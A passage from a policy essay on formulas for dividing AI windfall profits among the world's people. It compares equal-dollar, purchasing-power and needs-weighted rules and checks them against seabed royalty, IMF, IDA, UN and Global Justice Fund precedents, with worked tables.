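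There are still reasons to give people access to AI directly. Direct access adds to the supply of a service instead of to the demand for local goods, so it should put less pressure on prices. The Mexican study that Egger and colleagues cite found that food parcels lowered local food prices, while cash raised them. A share that people can't sell also guarantees access when AI is scarce. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman describes a future in which people buy intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water. He says that if there isn't enough computing power, its price gets very high and "it kind of goes to rich people".

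If people can resell their shares of AI access, a student in Lagos gets more for hers when the price rises, and she is likely to sell it to a designer in Zurich. She then has the same money as everyone else but no AI. A fund meant to give people money should allow resale, while one meant to give them AI should ban it and also pay for the phone and electricity they need to use it.

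## Equal shares per person or larger shares for the poor

A fund that pays in cash at a fair exchange rate still has to decide whether to pay poor people more than rich people. The equal-dollar and equal-purchasing-power rules both ignore what people already have, so a banker and a street seller in Lagos get the same payment. Founders who want to give poor people more can't do so by promising everyone an "equal benefit", because, as the lunch example showed, equal gains in well-being require much larger payments to the rich.

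At an inequality aversion (η) of 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so the same percentage rise in income adds the same amount of well-being at any income level. A $100 payment to someone with an income of $1,000 adds as much well-being as a $5,000 payment to someone with an income of $50,000.

Higher values widen the gap. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a value of 1.25 to HM Treasury, the British finance ministry. At that value, the man needs about $14,800 to gain as much well-being as she gains from $100. At 2, no sum is enough, not even a billion dollars.

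The table shows $4,000 divided among three people in one country, with η set to 1. The total gain is in doublings of income, so 1 is the gain from doubling one person's income.

| | Person on $1,000 | Person on $3,000 | Person on $10,000 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | $286 | $857 | $2,857 | 1.09 |
| Equal dollars | $1,333 | $1,333 | $1,333 | 1.93 |
| Largest total gain | $3,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 2.42 |

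Giving everyone an equal gain raises every income by 29% and sends 71% of the money to the richest person. The total gain is less than half of what the fund would achieve by paying only the two poorer people. A clause should therefore avoid the term "equal benefit" and state how payments depend on income.

### What an extra dollar is worth

To find where its money does the most good, a fund needs to know how much one more dollar adds to each person's well-being. Suppose someone has an income of y market dollars in a country with price level p. She can buy goods worth y/p at American prices. One more dollar buys her another 1/p of goods, and each extra unit of goods is worth (y/p)^(−η) to her, by the definition of η. The value of an extra dollar is therefore proportional to:

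(1/p) × (y/p)^(−η) = p^(η−1) × y^(−η)

Prices affect this value in two opposite ways. Where prices are low, a dollar buys more goods, but a person with a given dollar income already has more goods, so each additional one matters less to her. The table gives figures for a person who earns $5,000 where the price level is 0.25, relative to a person who earns $5,000 where it is 1.

| η | Goods that a dollar buys | Value of each extra unit of goods | Value of a dollar |
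|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 times as much | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 1/16 | 1/4 |

At η = 1 the two effects cancel, and the value of a dollar depends only on income at market exchange rates. If two countries have the same dollar income, a dollar does more good in the more expensive one when η is above 1 and in the cheaper one when η is below 1. At η = 0, the fund would send money wherever prices are lowest.

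This makes a needs-weighted rule much less sensitive to errors in PPPs than the equal-purchasing-power rule, which multiplies each payment by the price level. If the price level is 20% too high, the estimated value of a dollar is less than 5% too high at η = 1.25 and unchanged at η = 1. Errors in income matter more. If a country's dollar income is 20% too low, perhaps because of a temporary fall in its currency, the estimated value of a dollar there is 32% too high at η = 1.25.

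For the four countries in the earlier example, average output per person can stand in for income. The table shows the value of one more dollar in each country relative to its value in the United States.

| | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| India | 13 | 34 | 56 | 93 | 249 |
| Nigeria | 19 | 58 | 102 | 177 | 541 |

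A drafter who uses published incomes in PPP dollars also has to divide by the price level, because those figures reflect what people can already buy but not what an additional dollar would buy. At η = 1.5, a drafter who skips this step would value a dollar in India at 19 times its value in the United States, instead of 93 times.

### Filling incomes from the bottom

These figures give the value of the next dollar only, which falls as the fund pays more. Suppose η is 1 and the fund pays someone with an income of $3,000 while someone else still has $1,000. A dollar is worth three times as much to the poorer person, so moving it to them raises the total gain, and moving more dollars keeps raising it until the two incomes are equal. The best use of the money is therefore to raise the lowest income to the level of the next lowest, then raise both together, and continue until the money runs out.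 Every recipient ends up with the same income in market dollars, and nobody who started above that level gets anything.

At other values of η, recipients in countries with different prices end up with different incomes. An extra dollar does equal good everywhere when their incomes are in proportion to p^((η−1)/η), where p is the country's price level. The table shows the final income of recipients in a country with a price level of 0.25 if those in a country with a price level of 1 end up with $10,000.

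| η | Final income in dollars | What it buys at American prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 1.25 | $7,600 | $30,300 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Extremely high | $2,500 | $10,000 |

Someone who cares about the total will accept that people in cheap countries end up with more goods, because money goes further there. Equal living standards become the fund's goal only when η is extremely high.

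Few funds could follow this rule exactly. They would need to know billions of people's incomes, and anyone below the final level who earned an extra dollar would lose a dollar of payment, which would discourage work and honest reporting. GiveDirectly avoided needing income data in its Kenyan experiment by paying households that had thatched roofs. A fund could also give everyone something and the poor more. The International Seabed Authority has studied income weights based on this idea for sharing mining royalties between states.

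### Estimates of η and official values

Most of the evidence on η comes from studies of particular countries. Freeman and Groom's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* collects estimates for Britain, many of them from a 2019 study by Groom and David Maddison.

| Evidence | Estimate of η |
|---|---|
| Current income tax schedule | 1.5 |
| Income tax schedules, 1949–2010 | 1.6 |
| How consumption responds to interest rates | 1.6 |
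| How much insurance people buy | 2.2 |
| Reported life satisfaction at different incomes | 1.3 |
| Groom and Maddison's combined estimate | 1.5 |

The tax estimates assume that a government sets income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being. At η = 1, this would mean taking the same percentage from everyone, just as equal gains would mean giving everyone the same percentage. If the rich pay a higher percentage, η must be above 1 on this assumption. The formula is:

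η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

If someone pays 20% of her income in tax, and 30% on her last pound, those rates imply an η of 1.6. But governments also set taxes to raise enough revenue, keep people working and win elections, so the result is only a rough guide to their views on fairness.

The other methods have weaknesses too. Insurance choices reflect how people feel about risks to their own money, which may differ from how they feel about inequality between people. The life satisfaction method comes closest to measuring a dollar's declining value, but its estimate assumes that people use the survey's scale in the same way, and its margin of error includes 1. The review also reports an earlier survey of experts, whose recommendations averaged 1.35 with a median of 1, and a survey of philosophers, whose answers had a median of 1.25.

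Governments already use such numbers to compare policies. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (February 2026), the British guide to judging public spending, weights money by dividing the national median income by the median income of the group that receives it and raising the result to the power 1.3. £1,000 for a household on half the median income therefore counts as about £2,460. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) used a value of 1.0 to compare people who live at different times.

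In June, Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes, from a plausible British range of 1 to 1.5. The Treasury changed its approach to discounting in *The Green Book* on 28 October, and the government has cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

In the United States, the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the White House guide to analysing regulations, suggested an η of 1.4 for agencies that chose to weight costs and benefits by income. The second Trump administration has gone back to the 2003 edition, which gives no value for η. A windfall commitment that may last for decades should therefore state its own η and not refer to a government's current value.

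The British estimates may not apply worldwide. The *Technical Annexes* report that tax schedules in other countries usually imply values between 1 and 2, while estimates from foreign aid can fall below 1. A low value from aid may only show that governments care less about foreigners than their own citizens, and that preference would be a poor basis for a fund meant to treat everyone alike.

Uncertainty about η also affects the weights more across countries than within Britain. Raising η from 1 to 1.5 increases the weight on someone with half another person's income from 2 to 2.8, but it increases the weight on a Nigerian relative to an American from 58 to 177. Weights of 58 and 177 both heavily favour the Nigerian, so the exact value of η matters mainly for formulas that set payments in proportion to these weights.

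The choice of η also determines how much money a fund should be willing to lose in getting it to poorer people. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. If the recipient has half the income of the person who would otherwise get the money, and both face the same prices, the transfer is worthwhile at η = 1 as long as no more than 50% is lost. The limit rises to 58% at η = 1.25 and 65% at η = 1.5. Between an American and a Nigerian on average incomes, the limit is above 98% even at η = 1, so high delivery costs in remote villages are rarely a good reason to pay richer people instead.

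### Four reasons to share

Sharing can have aims other than a large total gain. Four moral views about why people should share lead to different payments and different ways of accounting for local prices.

| Reason for sharing | Who gets the money | Effect of local prices |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total well-being, η = 1 | People with the lowest dollar incomes | None |
| Priority to the worse off | Mostly the same people | Expensive countries get more weight |
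| Enough for everyone | Everyone below a set standard of living | Payments rise in proportion to prices |
| Common inheritance | Everyone, equally | None, if shares are property |

Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, and the income gaps between countries give them a very strong case for paying the poor more. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, calculates that 1% of rich countries' output equals 153% of low-income countries' output at market rates. If everyone had their group's average income and prices didn't change, moving that 1% would add about 40 times as much well-being in the poor countries as it took from the rich ones, at η = 1. Such a large inflow would certainly raise local prices, but the gain would still be many times the loss.

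The philosopher Derek Parfit described a different view, the priority view, which holds that a gain of the same size matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. This adds a second number to η in the formula. If η is 1 and the weight on a person's well-being falls by 0.5% for each 1% rise in the goods she can buy, the fund should act as if η were 1.5. Prices then no longer cancel out, so at the same dollar income, people in expensive countries get priority over people in cheap ones. The priority view therefore gives some support to adjusting for high prices, but only between people with similar dollar incomes. It doesn't support paying the average Swiss resident more than the average Nigerian.

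Another view is that everyone should have enough. Harry Frankfurt defended it in 1987 with the example of ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when there are only 40 units. If each person got four units, everyone would die, while unequal shares could save eight. A fund that took this view could use the World Bank's poverty line of $3.00 a day in PPP dollars. A Nigerian living on $2 a day in PPP dollars would need another 16 cents a day at market exchange rates, or $58 a year, while an American with the same shortfall would need $365. The fund would adjust fully for local prices because the promise is about what people can buy.

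Frankfurt's view gives little guidance on what to do once everyone has enough, and a windfall might be large enough to make that a practical question. The World Bank counted 838 million people in extreme poverty in 2022. If each were $1 a day short at US prices, and prices where they live averaged 30% of the US level, closing the gap would cost about $92 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues' example firm would owe $488 billion. Even if the fund wasted half of what it spent on poverty, most of the money would be left, and the fund's founders would need another rule for dividing it.

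Common inheritance, Yelizarova's argument for a global dividend, gives a reason to pay even people who are already well off. A rich person is as much a part-owner as a poor one, and companies don't pay smaller dividends to wealthy shareholders. Equal dollar payments still help the poor more, since $100 is about 6% of average output per person in Nigeria and 0.1% in the United States. Governments can also tax the payments of their richer citizens and spend the revenue on the poor. But this view allows a fund to pay millionaires while other people go hungry. Someone who accepts the inheritance argument may still think that hungry people have a stronger claim to the money, as Risse's version of common ownership and the arguments of Dworkin and Sen would suggest.

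The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the payment returns something people already own or helps those who need it. A clause can serve both purposes, for example by paying half of the fund in equal shares and half in larger shares to people with lower incomes, but its drafters should state the purpose of each half. Otherwise recipients in rich countries will see the needs-based half as a cut in their dividend.

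### The dispute over equal emission rights

Philosophers and lawyers have already argued over equal shares in a cap on carbon emissions, like the one Van Parijs and Vanderborght proposed. In the disputed version, each country would receive emission rights in proportion to its population, and the governments of poor countries, where people emit little, could sell unused rights to rich countries.

In his 2002 book *One World*, the philosopher Peter Singer defended equal per-person shares of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions, arguing that nobody has a greater claim to it than anyone else. As a utilitarian, he could have supported larger shares for the poor, but he thought equal shares were a good political compromise because the rule was simple, and that they would probably raise total well-being anyway. To avoid rewarding countries for population growth, he suggested basing shares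 on the United Nations' forecasts of each country's population in 2050. A windfall fund that pays governments per resident could do the same, but if the fund paid individuals, it would be hard to justify to parents why their new baby had no share.

In *Climate Change Justice*, published in 2010, the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach rejected equal emission rights per person. They argued that population is a poor guide to need, that the rights would go to governments, which might not pass the money on, and that some of the money would go from poor people in rich countries to rich people in poor ones. They thought rich countries should help the poor by whatever means worked best, but that tying redistribution to a climate treaty would endanger the treaty, because states sign treaties only when they expect to benefit.

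This last objection has less force against a windfall fund. Equal emission rights would have required high-emitting countries to buy more rights, while a dividend gives money to everyone. The firm's home country might still object, because it could have taxed the profits and kept all the revenue. The objection about governments applies only if the fund pays states. The complaint that equal shares follow population is as strong for AI profits as for emissions if the founders aim to help the poor, but it does not apply if they aim to return a common inheritance, because shares should then follow population.

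Posner and Weisbach's point about poor people in rich countries is also a problem for needs-weighted rules, because most would use national averages. Suppose two countries have ten people each. In the rich country, nine people have $100,000 and one has $4,000. In the poor country, nine have $1,000 and one has $20,000. The fund has $40,000, and η is 1, so prices don't affect the result.

| | Equal dollars | Weighted by country average | Weighted by person |
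|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country, each of nine on $100,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Rich country, one on $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $1,300 |
| Poor country, each of nine on $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $4,300 |
| Poor country, one on $20,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Total gain, in doublings of income | 15.2 | 21.2 | 22.1 |

Using country averages loses only 4% of the possible gain, because most people in the poor country are poor. But the fund then gives $4,000 to someone in the poor country with an income of $20,000 and nothing to someone in the rich country with an income of $4,000, who can fairly complain. Equal payments per person include her but lose 31% of the possible gain. The loss from using averages would be larger between countries with similar average incomes, because more of the inequality would be within each country.

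A smaller fund would not reach the poor person in the rich country even with data on everyone's income. A $20,000 fund would run out after raising the nine poorest people to about $3,200 each. Using national averages therefore does less harm when the fund is small, and a fund that grows should switch to information about individuals where available.

### What people say they want

The most direct evidence on how people want AI profits shared comes from a 2026 survey that the Windfall Trust helped to run. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 55% of the 1,041 respondents, from 64 countries, preferred to give more to fewer people in genuine need when money is limited. Asked which regions a fund should serve first, 64% chose the poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty. Also, 65% of respondents would start where need is greatest, even if that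 slowed distribution.

Asked why people should share AI's benefits, 46% of respondents said that AI builds on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for the use of personal data. The most common reason is the usual argument for equal shares, yet most respondents wanted to put need first. They may believe that a common inheritance should first protect people from poverty, or they may have been thinking only of a new fund with little money. The questions were about limited budgets and where to begin, so the answers show little about how respondents would divide a mature fund.

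The sample is also far from representative of the world's population. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two-thirds were under 35, and the group was more urban and more active online than people worldwide. People without reliable internet access could not take part, although they are among those with the most to gain from a needs-weighted rule. The 55% figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points even in a random sample of this size, and the bias from recruiting online could be much larger.

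Better samples exist for a different policy, a cap on carbon emissions that funds equal cash payments. In the survey wording, given in *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2023), each adult in the world would receive $30 a month, and American respondents read that a typical American would lose $85 a month overall because of higher prices. Among 8,000 respondents, 54% of Americans and 76% of people in France, Germany, Spain and Britain supported the policy, according to the published results in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025).

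The researchers checked whether people were only trying to look generous. In one test, respondents said how many policies on a list they supported without saying which ones, and estimated support was about the same as when they were asked directly. When the researchers asked people to sign a petition that would go to the head of state's office, support fell by seven points in Europe and hardly changed in the United States. A made-up negative media campaign cut support by 11 points, and a fall of that size among Americans would leave the policy without a majority.

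In an earlier survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries, a majority in every country supported dividing emission rights in proportion to population. A global carbon tax that funds a basic income for everyone would have much the same effect on incomes, but support for it was much weaker. Among people who took a side, 49% in rich countries and 79% in middle-income countries were in favour. One likely reason is that respondents were told what the tax would cost them, but not what dividing emission rights would.

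Fabre's later survey covered 12,001 people in 11 high-income countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Of those surveyed, 68% accepted an international climate scheme with equal emission rights per person, and 64% accepted an income tax on the world's richest 3% to reduce poverty in poorer countries. These percentages exclude people who said they were indifferent, so they overstate active support. The two policies differ in too many ways to tell from these results whether people prefer equal shares or larger shares for the poor. When respondents designed their own redistribution of world income, nearly half chose one that would make them poorer, and on average their designs moved more than 5% of world income from rich to poor.

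None of these questions asked people to choose between equal dollars and equal purchasing power. The climate scheme offered every adult $30 regardless of local prices, so the majorities who supported it accepted equal dollars without comparing them with an alternative. According to respondents' written answers, the scheme appealed to them more for its international nature and its effect on the climate than for reducing poverty. A scheme to share AI profits would have no such link to the climate, so it might be more or less popular than these results suggest.

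## Turning the choice into a formula: persons, states and income weights

Once the founders have chosen a reason for sharing, they need arithmetic that an accountant can follow. One formula covers the equal-dollar, equal-purchasing-power and needs-weighted rules. It gives each country a weight, wᵢ, and pays each resident of country i:

F × wᵢ / Σ(nⱼ wⱼ)

As before, F is the fund in dollars and n is a country's population.

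| Rule | Weight of country i |
|---|---|
| Equal dollars | 1 |
| Equal purchasing power | Its price level, pᵢ |
| Needs-weighted, η = 1 | Average GNI per capita of all countries / its own GNI per capita |

At η = 1 local prices drop out, so the last row needs only incomes at market exchange rates, smoothed by the Atlas method. The average in that row also cancels out, because it multiplies every country's weight by the same number. A clause can therefore omit it and avoid an argument about how to calculate it. A fund that wants to pay half its money equally and half by need can run the formula twice, with F/2 each time.

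### The seabed formulas

The closest precedent for such a clause is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which calls the minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind". This idea resembles the argument that AI draws on knowledge everyone inherited. The convention set up the International Seabed Authority to regulate mining there, collect royalties and share them equitably.

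The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) finds two reasons for sharing in the convention. Mining has to benefit all humanity wherever people live, which suggests shared ownership, but the Authority must also give particular consideration to developing countries, which suggests redistribution. Its formulas have one factor for each reason. Let Pᵢ be a state's share of the population of all member states. The original formula gives each state a claim of:

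Pᵢ × (average GNI per capita / GNI per capita of state i)

The geometric-mean version takes the square root of both factors:

√Pᵢ × √(average GNI per capita / GNI per capita of state i)

In both versions, a state's share of the money is its claim divided by the sum of all claims. Both set η at 1, after the Authority looked at how members share the costs of the United Nations. A third version adds a floor and a ceiling to the original formula.

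| | Share of members' population | GNI per capita | Original formula | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 27.72% | 7.23% |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 5.90% | 3.34% |
| DR Congo | 1.25% | $500 | 0.10% | 3.50% |
| Somalia | 0.22% | $107 | 5.41% | 3.19% |
| Tuvalu | Under 0.01% | $5,475 | Under 0.001% | 0.0125% |

The original formula is the needs-weighted rule in the first table. The geometric mean is a different kind of rule because it takes the square root of population as well as income. Under it, India gets only 2.3 times as much money as Somalia, despite having 93 times as many people.

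The Authority preferred the geometric mean because it gave the lowest inequality and the highest global welfare of the three. But its main inequality chart compares the totals that states receive and treats equal totals as perfect equality. By that standard, the ideal rule would pay Tuvalu, with about 11,000 people, as much as India, giving each Tuvaluan over 100,000 times as much as each Indian. This test will always favour a rule that pays small states more per person.

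### Four tests

A drafter can test a sharing formula by imagining that a country splits into two halves with the same average income. Nobody's needs or ownership have changed, so the halves' combined claim should equal the old country's claim. Under the original formula it does, because each half has half the old claim. Under the geometric mean, each half has √½, or about 0.71, of the old claim, so together they have about 1.41 times as much.

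If India split into two members, its combined share would rise from 7.23% to about 9.9%, after rescaling all shares to total 100%. If it split into 36 members of equal size and income, one for each of its states and territories, together they would receive about 32%. Countries that merged would lose money in the same way. Seabed royalties are too small to make a country break up, but a windfall could be hundreds of times larger, which would give regions that already want independence a new argument for it.

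Under the original formula, a Somali's payment is about 18 times an Indian's, which matches the gap in their average incomes. Under the geometric mean, it is 41 times as large. The square root reduces the effect of income to a factor of about 4, but Somalia's small population multiplies the payment by almost 10. The effect of population is clearer for Tuvalu, which is nearly three times as rich as India per person. Under the geometric mean, a Tuvaluan would still get about 200 times as much as an Indian.

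A drafter should also recalculate the published figures. DR Congo's 0.10% under the original formula can't be right. Its population share divided by its income is 23% of India's, so its share of the money should be 23% of India's 27.72%, or about 6.5%. The geometric-mean column confirms this, since squaring the ratio of 3.50 to 7.23 also gives 23%. If the Authority had $700 million to share, DR Congo would receive $700,000 under the printed figure and about $45 million under the formula.

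The printed shares for small states also contain errors. Monaco, with about 38,000 people and an average income of $180,859, should get about 0.004% under the geometric mean, about 40 times the printed 0.0001%. Nauru's printed share is about half what the formula gives. A commitment should therefore make the formula binding and treat any table of results as an illustration.

The last test replaces the least reliable number in the data, Somalia's average income of $107, with the World Bank's current estimate of roughly $600. With everything else unchanged, Somalia's share falls from 5.41% to about 1% under the original formula and from 3.19% to about 1.4% under the geometric mean. Dividing by income makes payments most sensitive to errors where incomes are lowest, and the poorest countries often have the least reliable statistics. A fund can limit the effect of these errors by capping the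 weight, for example by treating every income below $500 as $500.

### Squires's revision

In a 2025 report to the Authority's Finance Committee, the economist Dale Squires revised the formula. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, describe it as an attempt to base the shares on equality of opportunity, individual responsibility and compensation for structural disadvantages.

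This changes what the weights measure. Average income shows how much a country needs money, whatever made it poor. An opportunity-based rule measures how much of its disadvantage comes from things outside its control, such as having no coast, few people or frequent cyclones. The argument resembles Arneson's and Cohen's distinction between choice and bad luck, applied to whole countries.

Squires measures such disadvantages with the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which the United Nations developed mainly because some small islands look too rich for aid but can lose a year's output in one storm. The index combines a country's exposure to economic, environmental and social shocks with its lack of capacity to withstand them. The formula now has three factors, population, income and vulnerability, so its geometric mean is the cube root of their product.

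Cube roots weaken each factor further. A country with an index score 50% higher than another's gets only 14% more. Population also has less effect, which makes the results of the earlier tests worse. The cube-root row below uses the same vulnerability score for India and Somalia.

| Formula | India's total relative to Somalia's | A Somali's payment relative to an Indian's | Effect of splitting a country in two |
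|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.1 times | 18 times | None |
| Square roots | 2.3 times | 41 times | Claim × 1.41 |
| Cube roots | 1.7 times | 54 times | Claim × 1.59 |

The case for mixing persons and states comes from the convention. The seabed belongs to humanity, which suggests counting people, but the Authority's members are states with an equal voice, and they have to agree on the rule. If the Authority had $700 million a year to share, Tuvalu would get under $7,000 from the original formula and about $88,000 from the geometric mean, which gives its government a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

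A treaty may need such a compromise to get enough signatures. A company that promises people money by contract doesn't need Tuvalu's vote, and has no reason to pay some people more because they live in a small country. If a treaty does need to win over small states, a fixed sum for each state is easier to defend than a formula that uses a root of population, because everyone can see what it costs. An extra $10 million a year for each of 200 states would cost $2 billion a year. A country that split in two would still gain, but only by $10 million a year, whatever the size of the fund.

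### When there is little to share

Greenpeace International, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, commissioned the 2026 assessment by Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet. They assume that six mines open by the early 2030s and estimate what Squires's proposal would pay governments each year, in 2018 dollars.

| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average African country | $344,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |
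| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |
| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million |

The first payments would equal roughly 0.001% of GDP. Mining companies would take 98% of the revenue at first and 94% later, although they would have to cover their costs from it. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet conclude that the main problem is the amount of money rather than the weights, and they recommend a moratorium on mining.

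Their average African country receives 0.49% of the total, so the money to be shared comes to about $70 million a year at first and $700 million later. That is about one cent a year for each person in the member states, and later ten cents, which is too little to matter to anyone under any formula.

The estimate for Brazil needs checking, however. Its $2.3 million is about 3.3% of the total, slightly more than its share of the members' population. A rule that takes the square root or cube root of population should give a large middle-income country much less than its population share, and Brazil would probably get well under 2% of the money. The conclusion about scale doesn't depend on this figure, but anyone quoting the payments for individual countries should first obtain the exact formula and weights.

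The Authority would share money among member states only after paying its own running costs, supporting the Enterprise (a public body meant to mine on the Authority's behalf), and compensating developing countries whose own mines lose business. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet found no guaranteed minimum payment to member states. A windfall commitment that shares "net proceeds" has the same weakness unless it lists the permitted deductions and caps them.

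The Authority's committee has also been developing a Common Heritage Fund, which would spend the money on research and training instead of distributing it. That may be sensible when each person's share is a few cents, but Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object that the fund would then be chosen because there was too little money to distribute, without states ever deciding that research was the fairer use.

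A windfall fund could start just as small. Under the schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, a firm with a profit of $400 billion in 2026 would owe about $2.7 billion, or 33 cents for each person on Earth. A clause could require the fund to hold the money until each share reaches a set amount, such as $10, and give a deadline for paying the money out or spending it on something else.

None of the seabed formulas has yet distributed anything. The Authority has approved no contract for commercial mining. At the Council's meeting in March 2026, delegates were still debating draft rules, including additional royalties to cover environmental damage (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

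### Four rules from other institutions

The IMF's special drawing rights (SDRs) are the largest recent case of an institution giving something to nearly every country at once. An SDR is a reserve asset that a government can exchange for a major currency, and the government pays interest on the SDRs it uses. In August 2021 the IMF created about $650 billion worth of SDRs and divided them among its members in proportion to their quotas, which are their financial stakes in the IMF.

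A formula guides the quotas, although governments negotiate the final figures. It weights GDP at 50%, openness to trade and finance at 30%, how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate at 15%, and its currency reserves at 5%, then slightly shrinks the differences between countries by raising the total to the power 0.95. GDP is itself a blend, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at PPP. The allocation came to about $900 per resident in Switzerland, $340 in the United States, $15 in Nigeria and $13 in India.

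That pattern makes some sense for insurance against financial crises, because a country with more trade and debt may need larger reserves, but it would make no sense for a dividend. A commitment that distributes money through the IMF under its usual rule would give a Swiss resident about 70 times as much as an Indian resident.

The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries, uses a rule that depends mainly on policy. In recent funding rounds, a country's allocation per person has been in proportion to:

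(performance rating)³ × (GNI per capita)^(−0.125)

World Bank staff set the rating, which gives the most weight to the quality of government. A country rated 4 gets 2.4 times as much per person as one rated 3, while a country with half the income of another gets only 9% more per person. Income matters mostly in deciding eligibility, because IDA serves countries with incomes below roughly $1,300 per person a year, with exceptions for small islands and some others.

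Rewarding good government under a windfall commitment would cut payments to people who already suffer from a bad government, most of whom had no say in choosing it, though it may be reasonable for a lender that wants its projects to work. IDA also gives each country a base amount whatever its population, about $20 million a year in recent rounds. That is roughly $2,000 for each person in Tuvalu and 8 cents for each Nigerian.

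The United Nations' scale of assessments sets what governments pay in, not what they receive. It starts from each country's share of world income at market exchange rates, averaged over several years, and adjusts for debt. A country whose income per person is below the world average then gets a discount equal to 80% of its percentage shortfall. A country with a quarter of the world average is 75% short, so it gets a 60% discount and the scale counts only 40% of its income.

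Each country pays between 0.001% and 22% of the United Nations regular budget, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%. In the scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays the maximum and India pays about 1.1%. The United States contributes over 80 times as much per person as India, while its average output at market rates is 34 times as high. Governments have therefore agreed for decades to contributions that rise faster than income, which is useful evidence for a drafter who wants income weights in a treaty. But they also insisted on a ceiling, and the United States pays less than its share of world income would require.

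| Rule | Effect of a lower average income | Effect of splitting a country in two |
|---|---|---|
| IMF special drawing rights | Less per person | Slightly more under the formula, but quotas are negotiable |
| IDA | Slightly more per person, if the country is eligible | A second base amount |
| UN scale (payments in) | Smaller contribution, even as a share of income | Almost none |
| Global Justice Fund | None | None |

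### The Global Justice Fund

The last row is *The Global Justice Platform* (Bothe et al., April 2026), a proposal by a group that includes the economists Thomas Piketty and Lucas Chancel. It would tax the world's richest 1% or so, build up a fund worth 60% of world GDP, and pay every country a dividend in proportion to its population, with no income weight. Poor countries would gain more relative to their economies because the sums per person are equal, and the rich would pay most of the taxes.

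From 2026 to 2100 the dividends would average 8.8% of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2% in North America and Oceania. They would peak in the 2030s at about 1,900 euros per person a year. According to the Global Justice Project's *How to Get There*, governments would have to spend the money on climate investment, education and health. Unlike Alaska's dividend, none of it would go directly to individuals.

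Equal sums per head still need a unit, and Bothe and colleagues use PPP euros. Their peak figure is consistent with this. Paying 1,900 euros to each of nearly 9 billion people would take about 17 trillion euros. They project a world economy of 141 trillion euros at PPP in 2026, which would reach about 190 trillion after ten years of 3% growth. The dividends would then be 9% of world GDP, in line with the 8–9% they give for around 2030 to 2040. The same calculation with output at market rates, 114 trillion euros in 2026, would give 11%.

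The accounts therefore imply equal purchasing power, but the plan for the world's currencies conflicts with this. The fund would keep its books in a new international currency that starts at the SDR's current exchange rates, which are market rates, and moves to PPP by 2100. If the fund paid every government the same number of these units per person in the 2030s, the payments would be much closer to equal dollar amounts.

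The table shows how far apart the two readings are. It converts 1,900 euros at the group's rates of $1.49 to the euro at PPP and $1.18 at market rates, and uses the 2026 price levels from the four-country example.

| | 1,900 PPP euros, in market dollars | 1,900 market euros, in market dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2,830 | $2,240 |
| Switzerland | $3,280 | $2,240 |
| India | $590 | $2,240 |
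| Nigeria | $450 | $2,240 |

The payments in the second column would cost much more in total, so a fund with a fixed budget would have to scale them down, but the ratios between countries would stay the same. An American's share would be over six times a Nigerian's on the first reading and equal to it on the second.

The choice of unit matters more because of how the money would be spent. The Global Justice Project suggests spending about 850 of the 1,900 euros on climate investment. Solar panels and turbines sell at world prices, and 850 PPP euros would come to only about $200 in Nigeria. Most of the rest would pay for teachers, nurses and clinics, whose prices are local. A PPP figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how much schooling the dividend can buy, but a misleading measure of how much equipment. Even in a proposal this detailed, "equal per capita" can leave a sixfold difference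 open, so a clause that says "equal" should always name the currency and the conversion rate.

### Who is counted

All of these formulas except the IMF's use population figures, some of which are old. Nigeria's last census, in 2006, counted about 140 million people. Current estimates are about 240 million, so projections of births, deaths and migration account for roughly 100 million of the people in the formula. DR Congo's last census was in 1984. India's was in 2011, and its next is due to finish in 2027. In 2022 a study for the United Nations suggested that Papua New Guinea might have 17 million people, nearly twice the official figure.

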